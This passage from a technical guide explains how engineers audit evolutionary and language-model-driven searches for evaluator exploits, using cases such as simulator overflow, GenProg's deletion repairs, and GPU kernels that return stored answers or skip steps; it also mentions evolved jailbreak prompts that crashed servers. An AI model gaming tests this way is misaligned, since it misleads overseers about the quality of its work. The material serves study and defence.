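In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the equipment that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on them to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the physics simulator.

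The evolved software created forces too large for the simulator to store. Numbers above a certain size rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 999,999 km, so the simulator sometimes calculated a force of zero when the hook caught the cable. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and therefore a perfect score.

A physical limit could have exposed this too. The cable has to exert an average force of *mv*²/2*d* to stop an aircraft of mass *m* and speed *v* within a distance *d*, ignoring air resistance. For a 20-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres per second and stopping within 100 metres, that is 360,000 newtons. The peak force can't be lower than the average, so if the simulator reports a lower peak for an aircraft that stopped in that distance, its force calculation is wrong.

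Early success may mean only that the task is easier than the engineer thought. Scoring a few hundred random designs before the run helps to check this. If several score close to the top, either the task is easy or the evaluator is faulty, and looking at what those designs do will often show which. A surprisingly simple solution can also be right, as Hodjat's multiplexer program was.

### When the numbers look excellent

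Scores may reveal little about an exploit. Krcah's pole-shaped creatures toppled over instead of jumping, yet their nearly tenfold improvement wasn't suspicious in itself, because he had just changed what the score measured. Creatures that really jumped well would have produced the same scores, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching.

A plot of score against body height might have raised the suspicion sooner. A pole that turns upside down lifts its foot by roughly its own length, so the two would probably have risen together. But somebody has to think of making that plot, whereas watching a creature for a few seconds requires no theory of what might be wrong. An engineer should watch the leading designs at regular intervals, or read a sample of their outputs if the designs are programs.

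### Different designs with the same top score

When many unrelated designs reach the top score at about the same time, the most likely explanation is something they share, often the evaluator. This pattern first revealed the deleted target files in GenProg.

A similar warning sign appeared in the four-run sweep in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, where two runs with different settings both finished on 95.6 while the other two reached only 28.9 and 20.6. Both winning programs were returning the full memory because a step was missing. When the researchers restored that step, so that the programs discarded 88% of the memory, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, a 41-point difference that the exploit had hidden.

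Software could help to find such groups. Sakarvadia and colleagues measure the variety in a set of programs by converting each program into a vector that represents its content, then subtracting the average similarity between pairs of vectors from 1. On average, variety fell during their runs as new programs came to resemble the old ones, so a set of top scorers that is more varied than the rest of the population would be unusual late in a run. They didn't use the measure to detect exploits, so their results don't show how well it would work. It would miss an exploit that spread from a single ancestor, because the programs carrying it would look alike.

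### Scores that change on rerunning

If a design's score changes from one evaluation to the next, the score is partly noise. Selection favours designs that scored well by luck, so the winner's score will probably fall when the engineer evaluates the design again. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared automated methods for designing agent scaffolds, the code that organises a language model's work on a task. The evaluations were so noisy that every method chose a scaffold that did worse than a simple majority vote.

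Averaging *r* independent evaluations divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*r*. In the earlier example, where true quality had a standard deviation of 2 points and error one of 10, the score of the best of 16 candidates was about 17 points too high on average. If the error is all noise, evaluating each candidate 25 times reduces the error's standard deviation to 2 points and the average overstatement to 2.5, but the search then needs 25 times as many evaluations. Rerunning only the leading candidates takes fewer, and the new average should leave out the score that put them in the lead.

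A score that holds steady across runs rules out luck but not a fault in the evaluator. If one design's score varies much more than those of similar designs, the score may depend on some accidental condition that changes between runs.

### A widening gap with held-out scores

During a run, the optimised score should rise with the held-out score. If the optimised score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls, the search is improving something that the held-out score doesn't reward.

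Google DeepMind researchers watched for signs of an exploit when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes for Gemini. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the search generated about 2,500 designs and scored them on a weighted combination of error rates. The researchers also tracked metrics that were not included in the score. They usually started with a small run and investigated why these held-out metrics lagged behind the optimised ones before launching a larger run.

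One cause was noise, because a probe's error rate depends partly on the random numbers that set its starting state. The researchers believe that a large early improvement came from lucky starts. They reduced the noise by training each design from several random starts at every evaluation. They also tried simulating a simplified search, with assumed distributions for real improvements and for noise, to decide whether more precise measurements would be worth the computing time. The error on the final test fell from 3.5% for the starting design to 2.5% for the best evolved one, a smaller improvement than expected from the scores during the run.

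The final tests also exposed weaknesses in detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The starting design missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, while an evolved design from early in the run missed 42% and one from the end missed 11%. As far as the paper reports, neither evolved design exploited a fault in the evaluator, but selection did nothing to preserve an ability that the score did not measure. An engineer who looked only at the combined test error would have seen an improvement in both.

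A separate search in the same project, which evolved jailbreak prompts, did find an exploit. Some prompts became so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted a missing reply as a success until the researchers changed the rule.

A held-out score doesn't help detect an exploit if the held-out test has the same fault as the evaluator. The program from iteration 1264 of the KV-cache search scored 96.1 on the first test stage and 95.6 on the second. The second stage used more test items, but both stages accepted the untrimmed list, so the two scores barely differed.

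### Exploits with a modest gain

An exploit that produces a modest, plausible gain shows none of these signs. Suppose the fastest correct program for the operation that needs at least 0.67 ms takes 1.2 ms, and another program takes 1.0 ms by skipping a small step of the calculation. That time is well above the minimum and will appear again on every rerun. If the correctness check is too loose to detect the missing step, it will probably miss it on held-out inputs too.

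In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a check for programs that ran faster than the hardware allows seldom flagged anything, because most exploits weren't that fast. A language model that compared each program's code with the reference found many more exploits. Some programs skipped a step, some returned a stored answer, and some replaced a complicated function with a straight line fitted to the benchmark's inputs.

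In one set-up using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, removing the rejected programs reduced the average speed-up over the standard PyTorch library from 5.34 times to 2.85 times. Exploits accounted for most of the difference, although the researchers also removed programs that merely combined PyTorch's own functions. The hardware limit would have allowed an average speed-up of 7.46 times, so exploits could inflate the results considerably without exceeding it, and checking run times alone would have left most of the inflation in place. These figures depend on the judgement of the model that read the code.

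Some audits should therefore go to candidates chosen at random from the good scorers with no warning signs. As with failed attacks on an evaluator, 59 passes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, an exploit rate above 5% in that group, but only for exploits the audit can recognise. The passes are weak evidence about the winner, because the search didn't choose it at random.

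## Repeating the evaluation in a changed simulator or in the real world

When a design runs in a simulator, the auditor can change the simulator and score the design again. If the change removes the feature that an exploit depends on and keeps the task the same, a design that uses the exploit should score lower, while a sound design should score about as well as before. The auditor doesn't know in advance which feature a suspicious design depends on, so it makes sense to start with the changes that take the least effort. The table lists the changes roughly in order of effort.

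| Change | Extra work for one design | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step | Minutes, since halving the step only doubles the computing time | Energy from integration errors; collisions that the simulator notices too late |
| Another integration method | Minutes, if the simulator offers one | Energy from integration errors |
| More or less noise | Tens of runs | Reliance on exact repetition, or on the noise itself |
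| Altered physical constants or solver settings | Tens to hundreds of runs | Reliance on one exact value, such as a certain friction |
| Independent simulator | Days or weeks to rebuild the task | Faults in one simulator's physics |
| Physical trial | Often weeks, plus materials | Whatever the simulators leave out |

### A smaller time step

A simulator moves time forward in small steps. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. For a step of length *h*, a part with position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a* gets

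new position = *x* + *hv*, new velocity = *v* + *ha*.

Take a limb that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. Its acceleration is −*ω*²*x*, where *ω* is the angular frequency (2π times the number of swings per second), and its energy is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*². Putting the new position and velocity into that formula gives

(*v* − *hω*²*x*)² + *ω*²(*x* + *hv*)² = (1 + *ω*²*h*²)(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²).

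A real spring without friction would keep its energy, but each simulated step multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)², where *ω* is the angular frequency in radians per second and *h* is the step length in seconds. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a slow motion at *ω* = 2 grows by only 4% in a second, which few people would notice. At *ω* = 20, about three swings per second, it grows about 50-fold. Halving the step reduces the growth to 2% for the slow motion and about 7-fold for the fast one. At a quarter of the original step, the fast motion's energy still grows 2.7-fold.

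Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which Lehman and colleagues report worked well for typical motion. But some of his swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The figures for a spring don't apply exactly to these creatures, because muscles drive their limbs and water resists the motion. Halving the time step should still have slowed the twitching swimmers sharply while hardly affecting slow paddlers.

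Switching the integration method tests for the same fault. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method calculates the motion at four points within each step. At *ω* = 20 and a step of 0.01 seconds, it changes the spring's energy by less than 0.01% over one second. Sims's published simulator used a related method that estimates its error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

A more accurate integration method doesn't necessarily fix collision errors. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to knock two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. If a score falls when the time step is reduced but not when the integration method changes, collision handling is a more likely cause than integration error.

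Nick Cheney and colleagues had a collision problem of this kind with soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step by the number of cells, using smaller steps for larger bodies on the assumption that larger bodies were less stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which therefore got a large step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out with a force that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

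A cell moving down at speed *v* can sink up to *vh* into the ground before the simulator detects the contact, where *h* is the time step. If the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness *k*, the cell can gain up to ½*k*(*vh*)² of energy that no muscle supplied. Halving the time step cuts this limit to a quarter. An auditor testing such a robot has to set the time step by hand, because the simulator would otherwise select the large one again.

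Cheney's team increased the damping at contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted the time step calculation so that cells sank less. The minimum size only prevented the exploit the search had found, and a larger robot with a fast enough foot might still have sunk into the ground. The new time step calculation dealt with the cause. An engineer can check a repair like this by running the old vibrating robot in the new simulator with the size rule switched off.

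### How large a drop counts as evidence

No fixed percentage drop in score identifies an exploit in every simulator, because changing the simulator can also shift the scores of sound designs. The auditor first needs a new average score for the design in the unchanged simulator, because the winning score probably includes some luck. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and the auditor does 25 runs in each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/25), or about 2.8 points. A drop of less than about 6 points could then be due to chance.

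A larger drop shows that the change affected the design, but the auditor also needs to know how much it affects designs that don't cheat. For comparison, the auditor can test hand-built designs and early candidates that somebody has watched working properly. If ten of these lose between 2% and 9% of their scores when the time step is halved, a 7% loss for the winning design is unremarkable, but a 40% loss needs an explanation.

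By halving the time step repeatedly, the auditor can also estimate how much of the score is false. Once the step is small enough, the error from Euler's method shrinks in proportion to it. Suppose a robot travels 10 metres at the original step, 6 at half the step and 4 at a quarter. The first halving reduces the distance by 4 metres and the second by 2, so further halvings should reduce it by 1, then 0.5, and the distance should approach 2 metres. About 80% of the original score therefore came from the size of the step. This estimate works only when the drops shrink steadily. The energy of the fast spring falls from 50 to 7 to 2.7 times its true value, and those drops are too uneven to extrapolate from.

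### More noise and less noise

In a simulator without noise, the same situation always leads to the same result, and a design can come to rely on that. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey studied this effect in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They built a simulator from measurements of its sensors and motors, then evolved neural networks to control the robot. They tried three levels of noise: none, the level measured on the real robot, and twice that level. At each level they did five evolutionary runs for avoiding obstacles and five for driving towards a lamp.

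The researchers then loaded the evolved networks into the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10. For avoiding obstacles, the average score was 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For seeking the lamp, the averages were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective and come from few runs, so the averages alone are modest evidence, but the researchers could also explain why particular controllers failed.

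One obstacle-avoider evolved without noise always turned through exactly 90 degrees, so in simulation it circled the arena indefinitely. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it couldn't keep to this circuit, and it hit objects because its controller was blind on one side. A lamp-seeker evolved with double noise failed because it depended on the extra noise. When it faced the lamp, the readings from its two light sensors were both slightly below the threshold, and only the extra noise pushed them over it together and drove the robot forwards. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. An auditor who only added noise would probably have missed this second controller, so the test should also lower the noise.

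Jakobi later used much stronger noise in what he called minimal simulations. These modelled only the features of the world that the task needed and varied everything else at random so that no controller could depend on it. Controllers that succeeded reliably in such a simulation also worked robustly on a real Khepera robot, and on a robot that had to tell a triangle from a square by sight.

A simulator's noise model can itself rest on a wrong assumption. Simulators commonly gave each sensor its own independent errors, but *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reports that evolved controllers transferred better when the noise model also included errors that sensors share. Averaging eight sensors makes the noise nearly three times smaller if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it at all if the errors are identical. A controller that averages its sensors could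 therefore pass a test with independent noise at any realistic level and still fail on a robot whose sensors all drift together.

### A simulator learned from data

Some simulators are neural networks that have learned to predict what happens next. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes one trained on 10,000 randomly played games of a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The player must dodge fireballs from monsters across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. The network learned to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a simple controller that played only inside the network's version of the game.

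In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. Sometimes its movement made a fireball disappear as it began to form. The network had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random players seldom reached. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing all of a game engine's memory.

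The researchers raised the network's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are, to make it harder to exploit. They evolved a new controller at each temperature and tested each one in 100 real games. The figures after ± show how much scores varied between games.

| Temperature | Score inside the network | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
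| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the network did no better in the real game than random play. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so selection couldn't favour dodging. If both averages come from 100 games, the drop of 277 points at 1.00 is about three standard errors and so probably real, but it is only a seventh of the drop at 0.10. At 1.15, the score rose in the real game because the randomness had made the network's version harder than the original.

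Ha and Schmidhuber used noise during the search, as Jakobi did, and then used the real game to find which temperature worked best. An auditor could also rescore a finished controller inside the same network at a higher temperature. The controller trained at 0.10 would then face fireballs it had never learned to dodge and would probably do badly, which would reveal the exploit before anyone ran the real game.

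### Physical constants and solver settings

An auditor can also vary the friction of the floor, the weight of a part or the strength of a motor. The range should reflect what people know about the real values. If measurements put a floor's friction between 0.6 and 0.8, a robot that walks only at 0.70 isn't ready for that floor, whether or not it exploits a flaw in the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes simulators whose parameters are wrong from simulators that lack a mechanism. Varying the parameters tests only for the first problem. For example, if the simulated legs can't bend, changing the friction won't show how the robot would walk on legs that do.

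Solver settings, which control how the simulator calculates forces and contacts, need testing too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in simulated tasks where robots put objects into containers. In one run, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. PhysX, the physics software, then detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two weren't touching. It removed the overlap within a single 4-millisecond step, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second.

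These robots used trained neural networks rather than evolved designs, and the fault usually lowered their scores by throwing the object out. But an evolutionary search for a throwing machine could easily select a design that triggered the fault, much as Sims's jumpers evolved to use a collision error. To study the fault, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket without a robot, at 300 slightly different positions, and changed one setting at a time. They counted a can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and ended at least 4 cm away.

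| Software and setting | Positions from which the can was thrown | Exit speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, original settings | 91% | 8.77 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 metres per second | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 |
| MuJoCo, faster removal of overlaps | 42% | 1.99 |

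Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed how often it flew out. Increasing the number of solver iterations, which should make the calculation more accurate, nearly doubled the exit speed. An auditor who had tried only these two changes would have concluded that the behaviour was robust. Passing such a test rules out only faults that the chosen settings affect.

Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a collision-detection threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. Version 5.4.0 made this threshold much smaller. In a set of scripted demonstrations of the basket task, the smaller threshold cut the number of runs with the fault from 18 to 1. Rerunning a suspicious design in a newer version of the same software is therefore worth the small effort, though a new version can also introduce new faults.

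The tool SimuGuard can test the effect of a single setting by replaying a recorded run. It rebuilds the scene from its random seed and repeats every motor command, so that the replay matches the recording bit for bit. It can then change the setting a tenth of a second before the suspicious event. Everything before the change is identical, so any later difference must come from it. The replay has to start at the beginning because the physics engine, PhysX, can't exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching.

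Replaying a robot's original commands in a changed simulator can make a sound design look bad. A walking robot that steers by its sensors would normally correct a small slip, but in a replay it can't respond and may fall. Letting the controller respond to the changed simulator avoids this problem, although the two runs may then differ in their commands as well as the setting. If a robot falls in the replay but walks normally when it can respond, its score probably didn't depend on the old setting.

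These tests can't reveal a design's dependence on conditions that nobody thinks to vary. Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that evolutionary experiments usually assess a controller in only one or a few environments, so good performance in others isn't guaranteed. An auditor who varies friction and weight but always starts the robot in the same corner doesn't learn how it behaves when it starts in the others. Listing everything that stayed constant across all the runs can help the auditor choose the next test.

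### An independent simulator

A second simulator can expose a fault that the auditor hasn't identified. PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart within one step, while MuJoCo, another widely used physics engine, does so over several. With default settings, MuJoCo threw the can from only 5% of the positions, so moving the task to MuJoCo would have revealed the problem even to an auditor who didn't know about the threshold.

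However, two simulators with different names may use the same physics engine. RoboTwin, the benchmark with the basket, runs on the simulator SAPIEN, which uses PhysX, as does Isaac Lab. Moving a design from RoboTwin to Isaac Lab could therefore preserve the fault the auditor hopes to detect. The benchmarks LIBERO and RoboCasa also share an engine, MuJoCo. The file describing the robot can carry errors between simulators too. If it gives a motor twice its real strength, the motor will be too strong in every simulator that loads the file.

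When two simulators disagree, the new one may be wrong. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) cites a comparison of two contact engines in the V-REP simulator, in which errors in an object's position and orientation were about three times as large with one engine as with the other. If the trusted designs also do badly in the second simulator, its version of the task needs fixing before a poor result there can count against the winning design.

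Some researchers build the second simulator into the search. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) describes a two-simulator approach to evolving whole-body movements for the Nao, a small humanoid robot. Using two simulators should make it harder for a movement to rely on a fault in either one alone. But neither simulator can then serve as a held-out check, so the audit needs a third simulator or a physical trial.

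### Physical trials

The reality gap is the difference between a design's performance in simulation and in the physical world. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* writes it as

gap = score in simulation − score in reality,

using the same measure for both. Even sound designs usually have some gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) divides its sources into dynamics, sensing, control and the design of the system as a whole. The auditor should therefore build a few ordinary designs as well as the winner. If the ordinary ones each lose about 10 points and the winner loses 50, the winner has probably taken advantage of something in the simulator. If they all lose 50, the simulator is poor, but the winner may still be the best of them.

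The antennas evolved for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission looked strange but passed when they were evaluated again. The mission needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a metre across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved designs in an electromagnetic simulator by combining short pieces of wire at different angles. The results were twisted, organic-looking shapes that an expert would have been unlikely to produce. Judged by appearance alone, they could have been exploits like Gagné's 20-metre lens.

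The mission had exact, measurable requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, and send enough signal in the required directions. Its voltage standing wave ratio could be no more than 1.2, which means that it reflects less than 1% of the power back to the transmitter. The team built the antenna, and tests in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements.

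On a model of the satellite, a pair of conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, a conventional antenna paired with an evolved one reached 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas reached 93%. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 with an evolved antenna on board. The team also built an antenna evolved for a communications satellite, and its laboratory results agreed well with the simulation.

Building the antennas showed that branching wires were difficult to make precisely enough. The score did not measure this difficulty, so the team restricted later designs to a single unbranched wire. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* notes that the first antennas were already in flight-qualification tests when the requirements changed. The satellites' new, lower orbit required a signal in directions closer to the antenna's axis. The earlier four-armed design had met the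 original requirements, but it sent no signal straight along the axis, so it could not be used. The team evolved and built a new design within a month.

Antennas are relatively easy to test this way, because a chamber can measure the same quantities the simulator calculates. Robots are harder, and engineers can't run thousands of candidates on a physical machine. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a method that runs a few candidates on the real robot and measures how much each one's behaviour differs from the simulation. A statistical model fitted to these results predicts the difference for candidates that have run only in simulation. The search then looks for candidates with a high simulated score and a small predicted difference.

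Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, it found controllers that worked well on the real robot after only about ten physical experiments. However, the predictions are least reliable for behaviour unlike anything in those experiments, and a search may find errors in the predictions just as it finds errors in a simulator. The final controller still needs testing in physical trials that were not used to choose it.

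A physical trial can repeat the simulator's mistake if it uses the same rule for success. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that inserts a part into a fixture. The simulator may count the insertion as successful when the part reaches the right depth, even if the part wouldn't hold in a real fixture. A physical test that measures only depth would make the same mistake, so someone should also pull on the part to check that it holds.

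A few successful trials are also weak evidence against rare failures. By the same calculation as for failed attacks on an evaluator, ten successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 successes in a row. The trials need to cover different floors, rooms and copies of the robot, because a physical design can depend on its surroundings, as some circuits evolved directly on hardware do.

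### Sound designs that fail

Changing a simulator can make the task itself harder. When Zhou and colleagues limited how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects, a can stopped flying out of a basket. But when they kept the limit on throughout new runs of a similar task with other objects, one robot controller's success rate fell from 87.5% to 50%, and another's fell from 95% to 45.5%. Both rates had stayed the same when they replayed the suspicious runs with the limit applied only briefly, around the suspicious event. The longer limit probably weakened contacts that the robots needed to do the task. An auditor who saw only the lower rates might have wrongly concluded that both controllers were exploiting the simulator.

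The original simulator can also cause sound behaviour to fail. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration of each task, which uses the exact position of every object. On the basket task, 22 of these demonstrations failed, and in 16 of them the simulated physics threw the can out. With the separation limit, 13 of those 16 passed. If a trusted design fails in this way, the auditor should repair the simulator before drawing conclusions about any other design.

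A controller that fails on a real robot may also need only a small correction. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier Khepera experiment by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi, in which controllers evolved in simulation transferred badly but worked well after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. The simulated controllers evidently contained something useful for the task, which would have been lost if they had been discarded as exploits.

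## Testing evolved programs on inputs the search never saw

An auditor can test an evolved program, which has no floor friction or time step to vary, by running it on inputs that played no part in its selection. If its score came from a pattern in the old inputs, it should do worse on new ones. Every such test needs an input, which is usually easy to produce, and a way to judge the output, which is harder. The table shows how the main tests produce inputs and judge outputs.

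| Test | Inputs | How the auditor judges the output |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | Cases of the same kind as before, reserved before the search | Stored correct answers |
| New distributions | Valid inputs of a kind the search never saw, such as negative numbers | Stored answers or a reference program |
| Random testing | Thousands of inputs from a generator | Conditions that every correct output meets |
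| Differential testing | Any valid input | The output of a trusted reference program |
| Relation-based testing | Two or more related inputs | A relation that must hold between the outputs |

### Testing a sorting program

Two conditions define a correctly sorted list:

- each item is at least as large as the one before it;
- the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

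GenProg produced a sorting program that always returned an empty list. It passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the program drops all three items, so a test that the output contained every input item would have failed it on the first non-empty list.

With both conditions in place, the auditor doesn't need stored answers and can test the program on thousands of random lists. These tests also expose a program that has memorised the sorted versions of the search's own test lists, since it will fail on almost any other list.

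Random testing finds a fault only if the generator produces inputs that trigger it. Suppose a program sorts correctly but drops repeated items. If each test list has ten random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, about 0.0045% of lists contain a repeat (there are 45 pairs, and each matches with probability one in a million). A thousand lists have about a 4% chance of exposing the fault. If the numbers lie between 1 and 10 instead, 99.96% of lists would expose it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark for graphics-processor programs, includes a generator that draws from several distributions for this reason. Some produce more extreme values than others, and some produce only positive numbers.

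Differential testing is easy for sorting, because most programming languages have a built-in sort function to compare with. The reference implementation can be slow, since the auditor only needs its answers.

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether a program's output changes as it should when the input changes. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. For example, the auditor may have no way to compute the shortest delivery route between 200 towns, but doubling every distance should double the length of the planned route, and renaming the towns should leave the length the same. A planner that makes random choices may return a slightly different route after the auditor renames the towns, so the auditor should compare average lengths over several runs before treating a difference as a fault.

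A worthless program can still satisfy a relation. For sorting, shuffling the input should leave the output unchanged, but a program that always returns an empty list passes that test. It fails a test that adds one item to the input and checks that the output also grows by one item. An auditor can first try each relation on a few worthless programs to see whether it rejects any.

Held-out cases take the least thought to use once somebody has prepared them. In *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that run on Huawei's AI processors, each task has 20 public cases for developers and 80 hidden ones for the official evaluation. Passing all 80 rules out failure rates above about 3.7% at 95% confidence, for inputs of the same kind. The benchmark combines both sets into one score, which can hide the gap between them, so an auditor should look at the two pass rates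 separately. For example, a program that passes every public case and 60 of the hidden ones passes 80% overall, but only 75% of the hidden cases.

### Repairs that pass the tests

GenProg scores each candidate repair by the number of test cases it passes. The empty list and the deleted target files that Lehman and colleagues describe were absurd enough to notice, but many of its other false repairs were less obvious. Published results had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) later examined those repairs, along with those of the related systems AE and the random-search system RSRepair, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

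The researchers first checked the repaired programs' outputs on the original test inputs and found that they were wrong for most of the defects. Some test scripts had checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which usually signals success, and not its output. The researchers then checked whether the repairs that produced correct outputs on those inputs were correct in general. For comparison, they built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or false, or making a function return early.

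| System | Defects with a reported repair | Defects with a repair that passes the original inputs | Defects with a correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (only removes functionality) | – | 27 | 3 |

Comparing program outputs, without adding any new inputs, cut GenProg's count of repairs from 55 to 18. Qi and colleagues then wrote new test cases to expose each remaining faulty repair, which reduced the count to 2. The benchmark was also flawed, because 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did, not bugs.

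Kali did as well as the other systems because most of their repairs also just deleted functionality. Of GenProg's 110 repairs that passed the original inputs, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. If a test suite barely uses a feature, deleting the feature removes any bug inside it and causes almost no test failures. Some of these deletions removed security checks and let attackers overflow the program's memory.

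Auditors of other evolved programs can make the same comparison by running a second search that can only make changes nobody would want. If the second search scores as well as the real one, the tests don't measure what the engineer cares about.

A second comparison uses the original program as the reference. A repair should change the outputs that the bug affects and leave the rest unchanged. Running both programs on many ordinary inputs will often reveal a deleted feature, because the outputs differ where nobody reported a bug. The auditor still has to decide whether each difference is a loss or part of the repair.

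In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used held-out tests to measure overfitting in automated program repair. They ran repair tools on small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool to exercise every branch of a correct solution, so one suite could guide the repair and the other could be used to check it. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. The tools did no worse than novice programmers, whose own repairs also tended to overfit the tests they had seen.

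#### Stronger tests don't produce better repairs

Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg on the defects it had repaired wrongly, using corrected scripts and test cases that exposed the false repairs. It produced no repairs. One likely reason is that GenProg couldn't express the correct repairs. Another system, SPR, could express correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those repairs. The fitness function also gave little guidance, because most defects caused only one test to fail. The broken program therefore scored just one point less than a perfect one, with no scores in between to show progress.

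*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for automatically generated tests. On 224 bugs in Java programs, adding these tests often changed which repair the system returned, but was not effective at turning wrong repairs into correct ones. A test generator can easily produce inputs, but it can't get the correct outputs by running the program under repair, because that program has the bug.

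Some systems avoid needing to know the correct output by looking for crashes, which count as failures whatever the output should be. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a system called FuzzRepair that searches for repairs and new test inputs at the same time, and cites an earlier system, Fix2Fit, that looks for inputs that crash the repaired program. However, a program that has lost a feature may still run without crashing. Inputs that help to choose the repair during the search are also no longer held out, so the final audit needs different ones.

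#### Results with current language models

Weak tests are still common. Zhong and colleagues, who built the attack-and-repair loop for evaluators, also audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Language models given only the task description could pass the checks by cheating on 323 of them, or 16%.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, test generated programs inside the software that would use them. They took 31 changes that developers had made to PyTorch and similar AI software, and asked language models to write the same graphics-processor code from a description. They run the usual tests on each program, then put it into the full software and measure the accuracy and speed of an AI model that depends on it. On average, the language models succeeded at 18.71% of the tasks, and the AI model kept its accuracy in 47.65% of cases. This approach needs no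 separate list of unusual inputs, because the full software supplies realistic ones.

In both studies, models wrote the code without an evolutionary search. The results are evidence that bad programs pass tests, but they don't measure how often a search would find such programs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves programs for graphics processors. The company Sakana AI presented it on 20 February 2025. A language model first translates an operation from the PyTorch library into CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its processors. An evolutionary search then tries to make the program faster. At each step, several language models receive up to five correct programs, ordered from slowest to fastest, and write new ones. The evaluator compares each new program's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed.

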